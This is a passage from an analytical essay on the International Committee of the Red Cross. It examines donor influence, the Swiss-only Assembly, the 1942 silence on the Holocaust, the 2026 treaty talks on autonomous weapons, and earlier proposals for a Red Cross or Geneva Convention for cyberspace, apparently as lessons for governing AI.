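Governments and the Commission had provided 90% in 2024, by the ICRC's count. Their share fell because they gave less, while private donors gave 30% more. Seventy-two governments contributed in 2025. The United States alone accounted for 25% of the budget, according to Swissinfo's *No immediate US threat to ICRC funding*.

Donors also decide where much of the money goes. In 2025 they restricted 55% of it to a particular country or something narrower. The other 45% was flexible, including a record 32% of the total that came with no restrictions. The flexible share has historically averaged about 30%, so the ICRC had more freedom than usual in 2025, though over a smaller sum.

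Restrictions of this kind may affect which wars get attention. The ICRC's *Appeal 2026 Overview* (2026) lists a budget of CHF 155.5 million for Ukraine, nearly twice Sudan's. Donors' preferences could explain the gap, but so could local prices, access, or the kind of help people need. Even if donors do influence where the ICRC sends aid, that would not show that they influence its judgments about who has broken the law.

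### Donors who steer and donors who leave

A donor might try to influence the ICRC's judgement, for instance by hinting that it would cut next year's grant over an awkward report. There is no good public evidence that this has worked, and the ICRC's dealings with the United States, long its largest donor, are evidence that it hasn't. The ICRC told American commanders in 2003 that their interrogators were mistreating prisoners, and it kept its interpretation of Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions after the US government objected.

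But a donor's influence would probably lead the ICRC to soften what it says in private or decide not to speak, and outsiders can seldom see either. The ICRC's public silence about Abu Ghraib in October 2003 is consistent with a fear of losing money, but its usual preference for confidentiality explains it at least as well.

It is much easier to show that the ICRC changes its plans when donors leave or seem likely to. In 2025 the US government sent it a questionnaire about the relevance of its work. The ICRC answered it, and also froze planned recruitment as part of CHF 50 million in precautionary savings, before it had lost any American money. Pierre Krähenbühl, now its director-general, said that several European states were also cutting humanitarian aid, to pay for rearmament. The US remained a donor, and in July 2026 it promised over $200 million to the ICRC and the Federation together,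 Reuters reported, and praised their speed in disasters and access to war zones.

The ICRC began shrinking in 2023, when it asked donors for a record CHF 2.8 billion and then had to make deep cuts. Swissinfo carried a newspaper report that it had turned to the Swiss government for help. By 2025 its budget was down to about CHF 2.1 billion. That November the Assembly approved a 2026 budget of CHF 1.8 billion, a further 17% cut, and the ICRC (2025) announced that it would eliminate about 2,900 posts, about a third of them through voluntary departures and unfilled vacancies. The ICRC counted about 130 armed conflicts at the time, twice as many as fifteen years earlier. In September 2026 its *Renewed Appeal 2026* (2026) still warned of "chronic underfunding".

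When an organisation loses donors, it depends more on each one that stays, which can also make it easier for them to steer the organisation. An AI evaluator with only a handful of developers as clients would be even more exposed to their influence.

### Do the cuts spare the lawyers?

The ICRC cut its headquarters budget by 18%, from CHF 243 million in the ICRC (2025) appeal to about CHF 200 million a year later. The field budget was cut by a slightly smaller percentage. Neither appeal overview gives a separate figure for the legal division. The closest is the figure for "prevention", the field programme that covers promoting and clarifying international humanitarian law and teaching it to soldiers.

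The ICRC budgeted CHF 160.6 million for prevention in 2026, or 10% of its field budget. In 2025 it spent CHF 169.3 million on prevention, also 10% of the field total. Legal promotion therefore seems to have shrunk roughly in line with everything else. The comparison is loose, since the ICRC spent only 88% of its total budget in 2025 and may again spend less than it plans.

Legal work is also harder to raise money for than relief. A government that wants to help Sudan can pay for a water pump there, but a commentary on a treaty isn't tied to any one country. The ICRC says that flexible money lets it promote the law, so the record share of unrestricted gifts in 2025 probably did more than any budget rule to protect its legal work. A body that only interpreted and monitored AI norms would have no relief work to attract donors.

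The ICRC has an endowment, managed by the Foundation for the ICRC, which was set up in 1931 to secure the organisation's financial independence and still provides a steady income. But private money can also come with conditions. According to the Foundation's *2025 Annual Report*, a private foundation in Geneva gave CHF 100 million on the explicit condition that the money be spent on the ICRC's digital transformation between 2024 and 2027.

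### An Assembly of Swiss citizens

The Assembly sets the ICRC's doctrine and the general direction of its work on developing the law, and approves its budget. The Assembly had 17 members in April 2026, according to the ICRC. They are Swiss citizens chosen by the existing members, and all except the president and vice-president are volunteers.

The rule that ICRC members must be Swiss began only as a practice, "perhaps an accident", according to an ICRC article, *The composition of the International Committee of the Red Cross*. The rule is now in the Movement's Statutes as well as the ICRC's own, according to the ICRC's *Policy for recruiting members of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2015), so the ICRC's Assembly could not drop it alone.

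The arrangement protects the Red Cross's independence mainly by keeping other governments out. If states elected the members, rival powers would campaign for seats and bring their conflicts into the Assembly. Donors cannot buy seats, and a government that dislikes a legal opinion cannot vote out those responsible. Swiss members can also discuss a war between, say, Russia and Ukraine as citizens of neither country.

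The disadvantage is that nobody outside can remove members who judge badly, and members may pick people like themselves. Before the Second World War, most members came from one social circle, Geneva's liberal-conservative Protestant middle class. The rule that members must be Swiss still excludes everyone from the countries where the ICRC does most of its work. The ICRC once hired only Swiss staff too. Ten years after it stopped doing so, foreigners held about 40% of delegates' posts, according to Swissinfo's *Fewer Swiss work for ICRC*. This suggests that a Swiss passport matters less to warring parties than the ICRC once assumed, but it doesn't prove that an Assembly of mixed nationality would work, because delegates carry out policy and don't set it.

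Co-option also gives no protection against the one government whose citizens are eligible.

### The meeting of 14 October 1942

In the summer of 1942 the ICRC, alarmed by the drift towards total war, drafted a public appeal about how all sides were fighting. Bugnion's *Dialogue with the past* lists its four subjects: the bombing of civilians; the tightening of the blockade; the deportation and massacre of civilians and the taking of hostages; and the fate of prisoners of war whom the 1929 Convention did not protect.

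Nazi persecution thus came under one heading of a general appeal. *The tragic story of Witold Pilecki* (2019), a review in The Spectator, goes too far in describing the meeting as a decision on whether to reveal what the members knew about Auschwitz and the extermination plans. But the ICRC's leaders did know a good deal. Bugnion has no doubt that senior officials had learned of the genocide by that summer. The man who drafted the appeal recalled, in an interview in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's collection, that by October "one knew deep down that terrible things were happening". Three weeks after the meeting, Carl Burckhardt, a leading member, told an American consul that Hitler had ordered Germany to be made "free of Jews". Burckhardt added that this could mean only one thing, since there was nowhere to resettle them.

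The members gave their views in writing and then met on 14 October. According to The Spectator, they voted almost unanimously against the appeal after two hours. Bugnion, who drew on the letters and the minutes, was struck by how helpless the members felt. Even those who most wanted an appeal thought it would change nothing. Members also feared for the ICRC's work with prisoners of war, and some did not want to embarrass the Swiss authorities.

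Philipp Etter had been a member of the Committee since 1940 and was also President of the Swiss Confederation, according to the front matter of the ICRC's journal for late 1942. The Swiss government did not want the appeal, and Bugnion concludes that Etter's intervention "certainly helped to tip the scales" against it. This conclusion is strong evidence of government influence because it comes from an ICRC director and embarrasses the ICRC.

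It is less clear how much difference Etter made. Farré (2012), in *The ICRC and the detainees in Nazi concentration camps (1942–1945)*, writes that the Swiss government saw the ICRC as an instrument of its foreign policy, while the Committee wanted an international role of its own. Some historians go further and argue that the government manipulated the Committee. *Neutralité et engagement*, Isabelle Vonèche Cardia's history of the relationship, emphasises shared political values and a sense of common destiny at a time when both Switzerland and the ICRC feared for their survival. If that is right, Etter may have told his colleagues little they did not already believe, which would fit the nearly unanimous vote. Excluding ministers would then have been only a partial remedy, because members who shared the government's outlook would have remained.

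### Was the silence defensible?

The usual defence, as Favez sets it out in *The Red Cross and the Holocaust*, is that an ICRC that appeared to take sides risked losing its main function, helping prisoners of war. The offended government might even have repudiated the Conventions, which still preserved some minimum of restraint in western and southern Europe.

The prisoners had a lot to lose. Germany held most of the captured soldiers, and the ICRC passed on their letters and distributed food parcels that National Societies paid for. Farré reports that the American Red Cross alone shipped over 200,000 tonnes of goods for Allied prisoners during the war.

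Nobody can know whether Germany would have retaliated. By Huber's argument about reciprocity, it had some reason not to, because the Allies held German soldiers, though far fewer of them in 1942. It is also unclear what an appeal would have achieved. The National WWII Museum's *‘Cold-Blooded Extermination’* describes how the Allied governments publicly condemned the extermination of the Jews on 17 December 1942. The killing continued, which supports the members who thought an appeal would be useless, at least for stopping the murders.

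The defence does not explain why the ICRC's private protests were so weak. Favez asks why nobody wrote to Hitler or Himmler, or sent Huber or Burckhardt to Berlin. In September 1942 the ICRC did send the German government a note, but it asked only that foreign detainees receive letters and parcels on the same terms as civilian internees. Its leaders did not take up the cause of Nazi victims at a high level until the summer and autumn of 1944. A few delegates in Hungary, Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria did save some people from deportation, so more was possible in at least some countries. Bugnion criticises the ICRC more for this timidity than for not making the public appeal, and he seems right. A private protest to Berlin would have put the prisoners at much less risk than a public one, and the ICRC claimed to believe in that method.

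The ICRC took a long time to say anything of the kind. In the 1980s it opened its archives to Favez, who concluded that it should have spoken out. In response, the ICRC first admitted that it had not tried every way of protecting victims, but described its information in October 1942 as "mostly indirect and incomplete" (JTA's *Red Cross Admits Failing to Save Jews During War*). In 1997 its archives director went to Jerusalem and called the silence "the heart of the moral failure" (JTA's *Red Cross Official Apologizes for Group's Stance in Holocaust*). Peter Maurer, as president, said that the ICRC had misjudged Germany by keeping up the illusion that the Third Reich was a "regular partner", a state that broke the law only now and then (The Forward's *Red Cross Admits World War II Failings as Holocaust Spread*). Neutral dialogue depends on the other side having some interest in the rules,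 and the ICRC went on assuming that Germany had one long after the evidence showed otherwise.

### The Swiss government since the war

Bugnion writes that after the war the ICRC redesigned its relationship with Switzerland to ensure its independence. But the two stayed close for a long time. In November 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the ICRC was considering a UN request to help inspect ships bound for Cuba. The Swiss Federal Council's *Procès-verbal interne de la 73e séance du 9 novembre 1962* (1962) records that ICRC member Samuel Gonard had given the Swiss president an account of the ICRC's meeting of the day before, while the ICRC was still undecided. The minutes do not show that this inside knowledge changed the outcome.

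Swiss diplomats still fill the top posts. Maurer had been Switzerland's secretary of state for foreign affairs, and his predecessor, Kellenberger, was also a former diplomat (Devex, *New Red Cross president takes office*). In October 2025 the Assembly elected Jürg Lauber as vice-president while he was still Switzerland's ambassador to the UN in Geneva. The Swiss government itself announced the election (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, *Swiss diplomat Jürg Lauber elected ICRC new Vice-President*, 2025).

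Lauber left the ambassador's post in March 2026 and started at the ICRC on 1 April, so unlike Etter he does not serve the government and the ICRC at once. Diplomats know how to negotiate with governments, which is much of the job. No evidence of government influence from recent decades is as detailed as the record of 1942, but because the ICRC's files are closed, it is hard to tell whether that is because the influence has ended.

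### National Societies and their governments

National Societies are by design closer to governments than the ICRC is. Under the Movement's Statutes, the ICRC can recognise a society only if the society's own government has recognised it as an auxiliary to the public authorities. The society must also have enough autonomy to follow the Movement's principles, including neutrality. A government may therefore ask its society to support army doctors or run ambulances, but it should not tell the society whom to leave untreated. A society that relies on its government for legal status, and often for money, may find it hard to refuse such an order.

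The German Red Cross under the Nazis was the worst case. Bugnion writes that its main leaders took part in persecution and genocide. Yet the ICRC asked it for news of deported people and wrote to its president about them, in effect making enquiries through an arm of the regime.

The Federation can discipline a society that gives up its neutrality, but it could not replace the head of the Belarus Red Cross. In 2023 that leader, Dzmitry Shautsou, visited Russian-occupied eastern Ukraine and said on television that his organisation was helping to bring Ukrainian children to Belarus. The Federation investigated and told the society to dismiss him by the end of November. The society refused, and the Federation suspended its membership from 1 December. Nothing public proves that the Belarusian government ordered the refusal, but a society in an authoritarian state could hardly have dismissed a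 prominent supporter of government policy without official approval.

The ICRC meanwhile kept working through Belarus. In December 2025 it helped over 20 vulnerable people from both sides of the Russia-Ukraine front line to cross by that route. Because the Movement is divided into separate organisations, the Federation could punish the Belarus Red Cross without closing a crossing that the ICRC needed.

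In an earlier dispute, the American Red Cross openly used money to try to get Israel's society, Magen David Adom, admitted to the Movement. The Movement admitted only societies that used the cross or the crescent, and Magen David Adom used a red Star of David. From 2000 the American Red Cross withheld its dues from the Federation, eventually tens of millions of dollars. The boycott was its own campaign, though the US government also wanted Magen David Adom admitted. In December 2005 governments adopted a protocol that created a third emblem, the red crystal. The following June the International Conference changed the Movement's Statutes, and Magen David Adom and the Palestine Red Crescent joined at the same time.

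The boycott may have speeded up the move to a new emblem, but it did not start it. The ICRC already favoured a new emblem, and Switzerland had planned a diplomatic conference on one for October 2000, then postponed it when fighting broke out between Israelis and Palestinians. Many people also thought the old rule unfair to Israel, so this was not simply a rich member buying a bad decision. Still, the American Red Cross could put pressure on the Federation for six years, which a poor society with an equally good complaint could not have done.

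## What can states do to resist?

A government cannot vote the ICRC's members out of office, but it can reject the ICRC's reading of the law, as two American government lawyers did over customary law. It can block a new rule or weaken the mandate to negotiate one. It can also leave a treaty, keep ICRC delegates out of its prisons, or let them in and ignore what they report.

Governments block and weaken rules at conferences, and outsiders can follow much of what happens there. The fullest recent example is the dispute over autonomous weapons, in which the ICRC is trying to set limits on AI itself.

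### The weapons and the proposed rules

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The ICRC (2026) and many states use this definition. For example, a soldier might launch a drone that attacks when its sensors detect a certain type of vehicle. The soldier may not know exactly what the drone will hit, or when and where. A drone whose pilot picks each target from a screen is not autonomous in this sense.

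Navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades. AI lets a weapon search for more kinds of targets, including people, but can make its behaviour harder to predict. Accounts differ on how far such weapons have spread. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls them "already a reality" and says they are spreading fast. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) knew of only a few cases in which armed drones had struck targets independently.

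In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that attack people, and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of an attack. It also wanted armies to use them only where no civilians were present, with a person able to step in and switch them off.

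In 2023, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons by 2026. They renewed the call in August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target people on their own (Al-Monitor, 2026).

That month the ICRC also commented on a draft by government experts meeting under the 1980 treaty on conventional weapons. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding treaty. The ICRC asked governments to keep the draft's ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, its detailed rules on human control, and its duty to test weapons in realistic, changing conditions.

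But the draft did not ban weapons that target people, and it omitted a limit from earlier versions. Under that limit, armies could have used autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. An ordinary bus can become a military objective while it carries soldiers, but by the time an autonomous weapon finds it, the bus may be carrying civilians again. The ICRC asked governments to restore the limit and to add a ban on targeting people.

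The proposed ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians, or to soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. It also feared that police forces would adopt them and that criminals and armed groups would acquire them.

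Better sensors might in principle resolve the worry about surrendering soldiers, but the ICRC also has a moral objection. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that an algorithm should not make life-and-death decisions, and that this is "not something that you can fix with better technology". A government that rejects the moral objection can hope that engineers will solve the remaining problems, so it has less reason to accept a permanent ban.

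### How a negotiating mandate shrank

The 128 parties to the 1980 treaty decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a proposal. Negotiators also tend to soften proposals to avoid an objection. The same forum still adopted a ban on blinding lasers in 1995, which the ICRC now cites as proof that early action works. But no army depended on those lasers, while several major military powers want autonomous weapons.

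Governments had to decide at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 whether to start negotiating a treaty. The experts had adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) described the proposals that circulated in October, the later of which were less demanding.

| Proposal in 2026 | What governments would produce | Time allowed |
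|---|---|---|
| Seven countries, early October | A draft protocol, which would bind states that joined it | 25 days of negotiation, ending in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, due to chair the relevant committee, 23 October | A draft protocol | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 |
| United States, at the conference | Non-binding guidelines | Five years |
| Agreed text, 21 November | An "instrument" that may or may not be binding | 2027 and 2028 |

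The seven countries were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold took as a sign of broad support for controls on AI weapons. Support for a binding treaty was narrower. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour and about a dozen against before the conference. Halfway through the conference, the group counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The size of the majority made little difference because the conference decided by consensus.

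Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and its later objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. It also argued that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) adds that Russia cited its own earlier paper, in which it said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions.

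Russia's argument about existing law is a serious one. A weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is already unlawful in most circumstances, and a commander who launches one is responsible for the result. The ICRC agrees that the old rules apply, but thinks they don't provide all the answers. Its proposal to limit targets to military objectives by nature, for instance, would forbid some attacks that are lawful today. The ICRC can use its authority as an interpreter of the law to tell Russia what the existing rules require, but not to create new ones.

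Both governments are also developing these weapons and want fewer restrictions on them, so the view that existing law is enough suits them, even if they sincerely hold it.

Negotiators agreed on a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The government experts will work on rules in 2027 and 2028, and states will not decide whether to make them binding until the drafting is done. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the deal showed diplomacy could still deliver "concrete results" in a divided world. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law found it disappointing but thought it "could have been much worse", according to a Reuters report, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), which The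 News International carried.

The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. Three days later, Spoljaric argued for human control at the UN Security Council.

Thöni's defence is partly reasonable, because the experts can keep improving the text and may still recommend a binding protocol. But the opponents gave up very little, because they can object again in 2028 to making the result binding. Meanwhile armies will buy more of these weapons and train soldiers to rely on them, so a ban will probably become harder to accept. The ICRC lost time in a similar way with its 1934 draft on civilians.

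Some observers and former military officials have suggested moving the talks to a new forum without the consensus rule, as Canada did with the landmine talks. The United States and Russia would probably not join a treaty on autonomous weapons made this way. It might still discourage other countries from buying the weapons, but its members would have to comply while facing armies that were not bound by it.

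### Leaving the landmine treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states argued in March 2025 that the threat had grown and that their armies needed every option for defending NATO's eastern border. Finland, which shares a land border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, gave much the same reason.

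The withdrawals were lawful. Members may leave on six months' notice, but a state that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine's president signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, but this rule would have kept Ukraine bound until its war ended. In July Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. A ban on a weapon is much weaker if members can suspend it when war breaks out.

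The departures also undo some of the ICRC's work in the 1990s to persuade officers that mines were not worth having. Minefields have since slowed an attacking army in Ukraine, and defence ministries near Russia have evidently reconsidered. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty, so proximity alone does not explain the departures.

The five states still face limits on where they can lay mines. They remain parties to the weaker mine rules of 1996, and customary law still forbids them to attack civilians. No state has withdrawn from the Geneva Conventions, although each Convention permits it. Governments have sometimes dropped a smaller commitment instead. In 2019, for example, Russia withdrew its acceptance of the fact-finding commission that can investigate serious violations of the Conventions.

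### Keeping delegates out

Russia is still bound by the Third Geneva Convention, which gives the ICRC a right to visit prisoners of war. In July 2022 an explosion at a prison in Olenivka, in Russian-occupied Ukraine, killed about 50 Ukrainian prisoners. The ICRC asked to see the survivors, but the authorities did not let it in. The ICRC has visited some prisoners on both sides of the war but has said repeatedly that it cannot reach all of them.

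UN human rights monitors, who work separately from the ICRC, have interviewed hundreds of Ukrainian prisoners after their release. Nearly all described torture or other ill-treatment. Ukraine let the monitors interview Russian prisoners in its camps, and some of them also reported abuse, most of which happened before they reached the camps. Russia gave the monitors no such access. This difference doesn't prove that visits prevent torture, because a government that tortures its prisoners has a reason to keep visitors out.

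In the Gaza war, both sides refused to let the ICRC visit people they held. Hamas and other armed groups allowed no visits to the about 250 hostages they took into Gaza in the attack of 7 October 2023. Israel stopped the ICRC's visits to Palestinian detainees after the attack. Some Israeli ministers said that Palestinian prisoners should have no visits while the hostages had none.

The reciprocity that Huber thought the ICRC needed worked against it in Gaza, since Hamas's refusal to allow visits to hostages and Israel's refusal to allow visits to detainees each became a reason for the other. Israel kept refusing after the last living hostages returned on 13 October 2025. Two weeks later its defence minister formally barred visits to detainees held under a law on "unlawful combatants", citing national security.

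The ICRC also took much of the blame for prisoners it could not reach, though it had no power to force its way in. President Volodymyr Zelensky publicly criticised it over Ukrainian prisoners, and many Israelis asked why it had not seen the hostages. It was still useful for tasks that both sides wanted done, such as collecting released hostages and Palestinian detainees and taking them home. But a government or armed group can accept that help while refusing to let anyone inspect its cells.

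### The ICRC's answer

The ICRC has responded by trying to make respect for the law a political priority. On 27 September 2024 it launched a global initiative with Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa, according to the ICRC's *From New York to Beijing*. They planned two years of consultations to produce practical recommendations, ending with a high-level meeting. Neither the United States nor Russia was a founder.

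States joined the initiative one by one, so a government that disliked it could stay out but could not prevent others from joining. This avoided a repeat of 2015, when a small group used the consensus rule to stop a voluntary meeting on compliance. The disadvantage is that the governments most in need of persuasion can ignore the initiative.

By the time of the meeting at the Dead Sea in Jordan on 7 December 2026, 133 states had joined. They issued the ICRC's *Declaration on Preserving Humanity in War* (2026), which Xinhua's *High-level conference in Jordan adopts declaration on upholding laws of war* (2026) describes in some detail. The states promised to protect aid workers, reject dehumanising language about enemies and support independent investigations of violations. They also affirmed that the military use of AI must remain under human control, which is much vaguer than the ban the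 ICRC had sought in Geneva.

The states' most demanding promise was to review their support for warring parties, including allies, in light of how well those parties obey the law, and to do so consistently in every war. This comes close to the ICRC's disputed reading of Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which a state must act when others break the rules. Governments that reject this as a legal duty may be more willing to accept it as a political pledge. The pledge will mean something if a state reduces arms supplies to an ally because of it, since a government that cuts off only its rivals probably wanted to do so anyway.

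In the declaration, the states said the main problem was putting the law into practice, not a lack of legal protection. This view fits the evidence from prisons, where the rules are clear and governments break them. It is less helpful to the ICRC on autonomous weapons, because Russia also argues that the existing rules are enough.

### Does widespread breach discredit the law?

The ICRC and its partners openly acknowledge that compliance with humanitarian law is poor. The initiative's website, Humanity in War, calls respect for even the most basic rules "shockingly insufficient". At the Jordan conference, Guterres warned of grave violations and "widespread impunity", according to Ammon News' *World leaders call for stronger commitment to international humanitarian law*. Oweis (2026), in *Jordan to host talks on upholding laws of war*, linked the meeting to fears, after the wars in Gaza and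 Ukraine, that states no longer respect the law at all.

Critics can reasonably conclude that the ICRC has failed as a guardian. It has promoted the Geneva Conventions for decades, and armies still bomb civilians and torture prisoners. In a 2006 study of twentieth-century wars between states, the political scientists Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco found no evidence that states which had joined the relevant treaties deliberately killed fewer civilians than states which had not. Public commitments may even help a government that breaks the rules, because it can point to its signature when others accuse it.

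Defenders of the law reply that people notice only the violations. When a pilot calls off a strike because children have appeared near the target, there is usually nothing to report. The ICRC has published a collection of cases in which armies respected the law, but it chose the cases, so they show that compliance happens but not how often. Nobody can count the attacks that would have taken place without the rules.

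Some statistical evidence supports the defenders too. James Morrow, another political scientist, compared how warring states behaved under several kinds of rule and found that their conduct depended heavily on what the enemy did. Reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. His results are compatible with those of Valentino and colleagues, since a treaty may do little for civilians and still help captured soldiers. Each side can protect its own captured soldiers by treating the enemy's well.

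The law also affects how governments respond to accusations. An army accused of bombing a hospital usually says that enemy fighters were using the building or that it hit the hospital by mistake, and rarely claims a right to bomb hospitals. Investigators can then check whether any fighters were there, and allies can ask for evidence. Such excuses are easy to make, and a false one may delay any consequences for years. But without an agreed rule, the argument would be only about whether the attack was useful.

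Finland and its neighbours gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty and waited six months to be released from the ban, which suggests that they took it seriously and expected to obey it while they were members. Russia has stayed in the Third Geneva Convention, although it keeps the ICRC away from many of its prisoners. A treaty's membership is therefore a poor measure of how well it works, since a state may stay because it finds the rules easy to ignore.

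It also matters whether critics are judging the law or the ICRC. The ICRC cannot stop an army from shelling a town, so the shelling alone is poor evidence that it has done its job badly. But that defence could excuse almost anything if the ICRC also took credit whenever armies behaved well. It is fairer to judge the ICRC on the work it controls, such as explaining the rules clearly, asking for access persistently and telling the right people what its delegates find. By that standard, the governments of Russia and Israel are mainly to blame for closing prisons to the ICRC. The ICRC still cannot monitor how the people inside are treated, and its skill in drafting and interpreting the law does not make up for that.

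## What happened when the model was tried in cyberspace?

Private companies build and run most of the internet, as they do frontier AI. The nearest earlier attempt to apply the Red Cross model to a technology that governments do not run was in cybersecurity. From 2015, academics and then Microsoft proposed a Red Cross for victims of hacking, a Geneva Convention for cyberspace, and a neutral body to name the states behind attacks. None of these came about as planned. The main result was a Geneva charity that helps nonprofits secure their computers. Meanwhile, the ICRC itself tried to protect civilians online.

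### A federation of emergency teams

The American law professor Duncan Hollis began by proposing a duty to help victims of severe cyberattacks, modelled on the duty to answer a ship's SOS. According to Temple Law School, government experts at the UN included a version of his proposal in the voluntary norms they recommended in 2015.

In *A Red Cross for Cyberspace*, Hollis and Maurer (2015) suggested a worldwide federation of Computer Emergency Response Teams (CERTs), specialists who deal with attacks on networks. The first CERT dates from 1988, when the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted the early internet. The federation would help any victim, whoever the attacker was. This neutrality had a practical purpose, because a hacked organisation may fear that government helpers will pass what they find to the police or intelligence services.

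In *A Global Cyber Federation?* (2015), a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris, Hollis asked why a few committed people could not repeat what Dunant had done. Dunant's committee had French and Swiss backing within about a year of its first meeting, but no government backed the proposed federation, and it never formed.

The teams were also an awkward foundation for it. *Are Cyber Security Incident Response Teams (CSIRTs) Redundant* compares them with the Red Cross Movement and finds that the teams lack a clear mandate and often have an uncertain relationship with the state. National laws make it hard for them to share data. A market in software flaws also damages trust, since someone who can sell a flaw has less reason to tell others about it. National Societies are close to their governments too, but the ICRC can refuse to recognise one that lacks autonomy.

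### Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention

In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a treaty to protect civilians from state hacking in peacetime. Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017) proposed that governments promise not to attack private companies or critical infrastructure, and not to steal intellectual property by hacking. They would also report software flaws to the maker instead of stockpiling them.

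In Smith's proposal, technology companies would have the role that the Red Cross has under the Fourth Geneva Convention. They would be a "neutral Digital Switzerland", helping customers everywhere and attacking none. The comparison had some basis, because company engineers are usually the first to respond when a state attacks a network. But unlike the ICRC, Microsoft sells products to the people it helps, and attackers often get in through flaws in its software.

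Governments responded cautiously when Microsoft presented the idea at a UN internet forum in December 2017. *A Digital Geneva Convention* (Ermert, 2017) reports that Australia's cyber ambassador, Tobias Feakin, warned of "decade-long negotiations" during which technology would move on and attackers would exploit the gaps. He preferred getting states to follow the norms they had already accepted. Bangladesh's information minister was more welcoming and called the proposal a start. Researchers at a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre rejected the idea, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *NATO cyber group rejects Microsoft's call for 'Digital Geneva Convention'*.

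No government opened negotiations on the proposal. States continued their own talks at the UN, where all members endorsed the 2015 norms in 2021. CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* observes that agreement, even when politically binding, has not been enough by itself. In 2026 states launched a permanent UN forum on the subject, the Global Mechanism, according to UNIDIR's *Cyber Stability Conference 2026*.

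Microsoft now describes a smaller role for itself. In Microsoft's *Cyberspace and the future of global diplomacy*, two of its "digital diplomats" say industry should have "a voice, not a vote". They add that the company cannot propose treaty text in formal negotiations, so it has to persuade governments to do so. The ICRC also needs government sponsors, but it usually has a draft to give them.

### The investigator nobody built

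Microsoft also wanted an independent organisation to establish who carried out attacks. Smith compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The new body would accuse governments in public, a departure from the Red Cross habit of private criticism.

Microsoft's *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online* proposed a group of experts, mostly from private technology firms, who would study only the most serious cyberattacks, such as those on power grids or financial clearing systems. Other specialists would review their findings before publication. Governments could contribute expertise but not veto a report, and they alone would decide how to respond.

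Microsoft also paid the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, for a study that proposed a consortium of non-state members. The Internet Governance Project (2017), an academic group, judged the study relatively independent of Microsoft.

When the United States blamed China for stealing government personnel records, China dismissed the accusation as neither "responsible nor scientific". *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, by Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, uses this exchange to introduce an argument that technical evidence alone cannot settle such disputes. People also need reason to trust the procedure and those who run it.

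Much of the best evidence about who carried out a cyberattack comes from spying. As SecurityWeek pointed out, an intelligence agency may be certain who was responsible and still refuse to show foreigners how it knows. A private body would have to reach its verdict without that evidence or ask the public to trust a government's secret file. Andrew Sullivan, a former chair of the Internet Architecture Board, thought attribution was easy in 90% of cases and very hard in the rest. If he was right, a new body would add least in the easy cases and struggle in the hard ones, where people most needed its verdict. He also opposed using national computer emergency response teams (CERTs) as arbiters, because it would politicise the "paramedics" of the internet.

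Governments had little incentive to support a body that might accuse them. Those that wanted to accuse others could already do so, and in 2017 Western governments began naming attackers more often and in a more coordinated way. Security companies also published their own findings, often faster and in more detail. Eichensehr (2020) argued that a central body should supplement this scattered system, not replace it, because attribution is more likely to help defenders and deter attackers when several parties do it. That seems right, but the fact that others were already attributing attacks also made the new body less urgent.

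### From accord to charity

Companies could at least make commitments of their own. In April 2018 Microsoft and 33 other companies launched the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, according to Global Partners Digital's *Microsoft’s Tech Accord*. They promised to protect users everywhere and to report publicly on their progress. War on the Rocks explains the accord partly as an answer to critics who had asked why Microsoft was writing norms for states, and why it was doing so alone.

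Apple, Amazon and Google had not signed the accord by June 2018, according to Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms*, though it has since grown to more than 160 companies. The accord did not create an outside monitor, so the signatories report on themselves.

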